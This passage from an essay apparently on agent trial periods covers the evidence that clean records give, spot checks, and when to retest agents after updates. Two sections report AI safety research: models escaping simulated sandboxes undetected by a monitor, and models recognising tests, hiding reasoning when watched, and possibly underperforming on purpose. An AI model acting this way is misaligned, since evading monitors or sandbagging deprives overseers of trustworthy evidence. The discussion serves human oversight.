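Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* gives a less dramatic account of what appears to be the same experiment. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues recruited 1,261 managers and gave them 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. They told each manager that the work came from an unnamed AI tool, a person called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was that managers whose companies already had "AI employees" monitored Alex-3's work 16% less closely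 than the unnamed tool's.

A difference that stands out mainly in one subgroup could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the label makes people careless. The risk is still plausible. One manager's company had an agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake, although the company had deployed it. Fuller recommends giving agents clear names, but a company can adopt the job description, the supervisor and the trial period without naming the agent.

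### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles n cases and experts find no serious errors. If its true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound is close to p = 3/n. The last column of the table shows what this bound would mean for a clinic that renews 20,000 prescriptions a year.

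| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The bound is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate. An agent with 100 clean cases may be nearly perfect, but the record alone doesn't rule out an error rate of almost 3%. That may be good enough for $300 food claims, since a 3% error rate would cost at most $9 a claim on average.

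For a drug that can kill, a clinic might want a serious error rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing that an agent meets this standard takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, or 600 working days at 50 renewals a day. One serious error along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. An agent that averages one serious error in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without one, and even an agent with a tenth of that error rate would fail to do so about a quarter of the time.

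All of this assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles, to 6% after 100 cases.

Agreement rates have wide margins of error too. If reviewers accept 95 of an agent's first 100 decisions, its long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With a threshold of 95 in 100, like the one for Nolla's acne prescriptions, an agent with a true rate of 91% would pass about one time in 10, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail about one time in 12.

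Spot checks work even less well for errors rarer than the one in 200 considered earlier. If an agent handles 1,000 cases a month and gets one seriously wrong, a reviewer who reads a random 10% has about a 10% chance of seeing that case. On average, it would take ten months and ten serious errors for one to turn up in the sample, and the clinic would need 29 months to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the reviewer instead read the riskiest 10% of cases, and half of the serious errors were among them, the clinic would have the same chance within five months.

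A record is also weak evidence about kinds of cases that it barely contains. Suppose that 990 of an agent's 1,000 clean cases were routine and only ten involved patients with failing kidneys. The upper bound is 0.3% for the whole record but about 26% for the kidney patients. Escalation makes this worse. An agent that passes its hard cases to people builds up a long record on easy ones, so a clinic that later wants to give it the hard cases has almost no evidence of how well it would handle them.

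### How an agent differs from a new employee

No resident has 30,000 clean cases either, and Utrecht's two discussions and two observations would prove almost nothing by this arithmetic. Supervisors can rely on so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. A resident who handles ordinary births well and talks sensibly about complications will probably recognize a dangerous birth and call for help.

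Nobody can assume this about an agent. Claude Opus 5, for example, succeeded every time on some of Li and colleagues' office tasks and failed every time on others. An employee with such a split record would be very unusual. An agent can also fluently explain what it would do when it doesn't know what to do, but its explanation is weak evidence of what it will do, because agents are often poor at recognizing their own mistakes.

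*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, proposes judging AI tools in medical education by their ability, integrity and benevolence. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, by Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), also applies entrustment to AI but points out that the analogy with trainees is limited, because an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's corrections and is not accountable for the outcome.

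The point about learning is slightly too strong, because engineers can add a correction to the instructions that every copy of an agent uses. The point about accountability holds, because an agent has no licence to lose, so the clinic can't rely on that threat to make it careful.

Copies of an agent are in one way easier to test than people. If 100 clinics each see 100 clean cases from the same agent, they have 10,000 in total, and the upper bound falls to 0.03%. The same total from 100 residents would measure only their average, and one of them could still be dangerous. But the clinics can combine their records only if they use the same version, instructions and tools on similar patients. Any flaw the trial misses will be in every copy.

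A firm can log every action an agent takes, which no hospital can do with a doctor, but a person or another program still has to recognize the bad actions in the log. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

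That was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Logs are worth keeping, but a log with no alarms is weaker evidence of good behavior than it was a year ago.

Withdrawing an agent's authority is also much quicker than dismissing an employee. A bank can cancel an agent's credentials in seconds. But if the agent does the work of 40 people, switching it off stops all of that work at once, so some banks are testing backup processes.

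The trial may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognized tests and changed their behavior. The company says a model could underperform on purpose.

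An agent can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does, and none of these findings comes from an agent that renews prescriptions or pays claims. New employees also behave better on probation, so employers keep checking their work afterwards. For agents, shadow mode on real cases should be more trustworthy than an invented test, as long as nothing in the files reveals that the decisions won't take effect.

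### When a trial should start again

Unlike an employee, an agent can become a different system over a weekend if its supplier replaces the model. Patil and colleagues warn that a model may get worse without notice after an update. They want medical schools to record the model version, settings and date of use, and to repeat their checks over time.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: a changed agent can't take consequential actions on the authority an earlier version earned. Binding rules are less consistent. The EU's RTS 6 requires tests of new trading algorithms, but Doctronic's original agreement doesn't tie its review phases to a software version.

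Part of an agent's record can still apply after an update. If the old and new versions reach the same decision on 980 of 1,000 stored claims, experts have to judge only the other 20. Some of those differences may be random, and running the old version twice on the same claims will show how many to expect.

If the experts find that none of the 20 changes introduced a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of new serious errors is 0.3%. The new version's rate of serious errors can't be higher than the old version's rate plus the rate of new ones, so an agent whose bound was 0.01% after 30,000 cases now has a bound of about 0.31%. That increase hardly matters for food claims. For a dangerous drug, the clinic would have to rerun all 30,000 stored cases to bring the bound down to about 0.02%. Software can rerun them quickly, and if 2% of the decisions changed, doctors would have 600 cases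 to read.

Stored cases can't show how the new version will question a live patient, so some supervised work has to follow. How much should depend on what changed:

| Change | A reasonable response |
| --- | --- |
| New model | Rerun stored cases, then shadow mode, then approval before action |
| New instructions or a new confidence threshold | Rerun stored cases, then require approval for the kinds of decision that changed |
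| New tool or source of data | Require approval for cases that use it |
| New type of case | Start a full trial for that type only |
| New medical guideline or type of fraud | Test the affected cases again, even if the agent is the same |

The last row is the closest equivalent to the expiry date on a doctor's entrustment. Unlike a doctor's skills, an unchanged agent's don't fade without practice, but what counts as a correct decision may change.

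A firm can restart a trial only if it knows the agent has changed. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. It can also run the agent on the same 50 stored cases every morning. If more answers than usual differ from the day before, the firm can go back to requiring approval before the agent acts.
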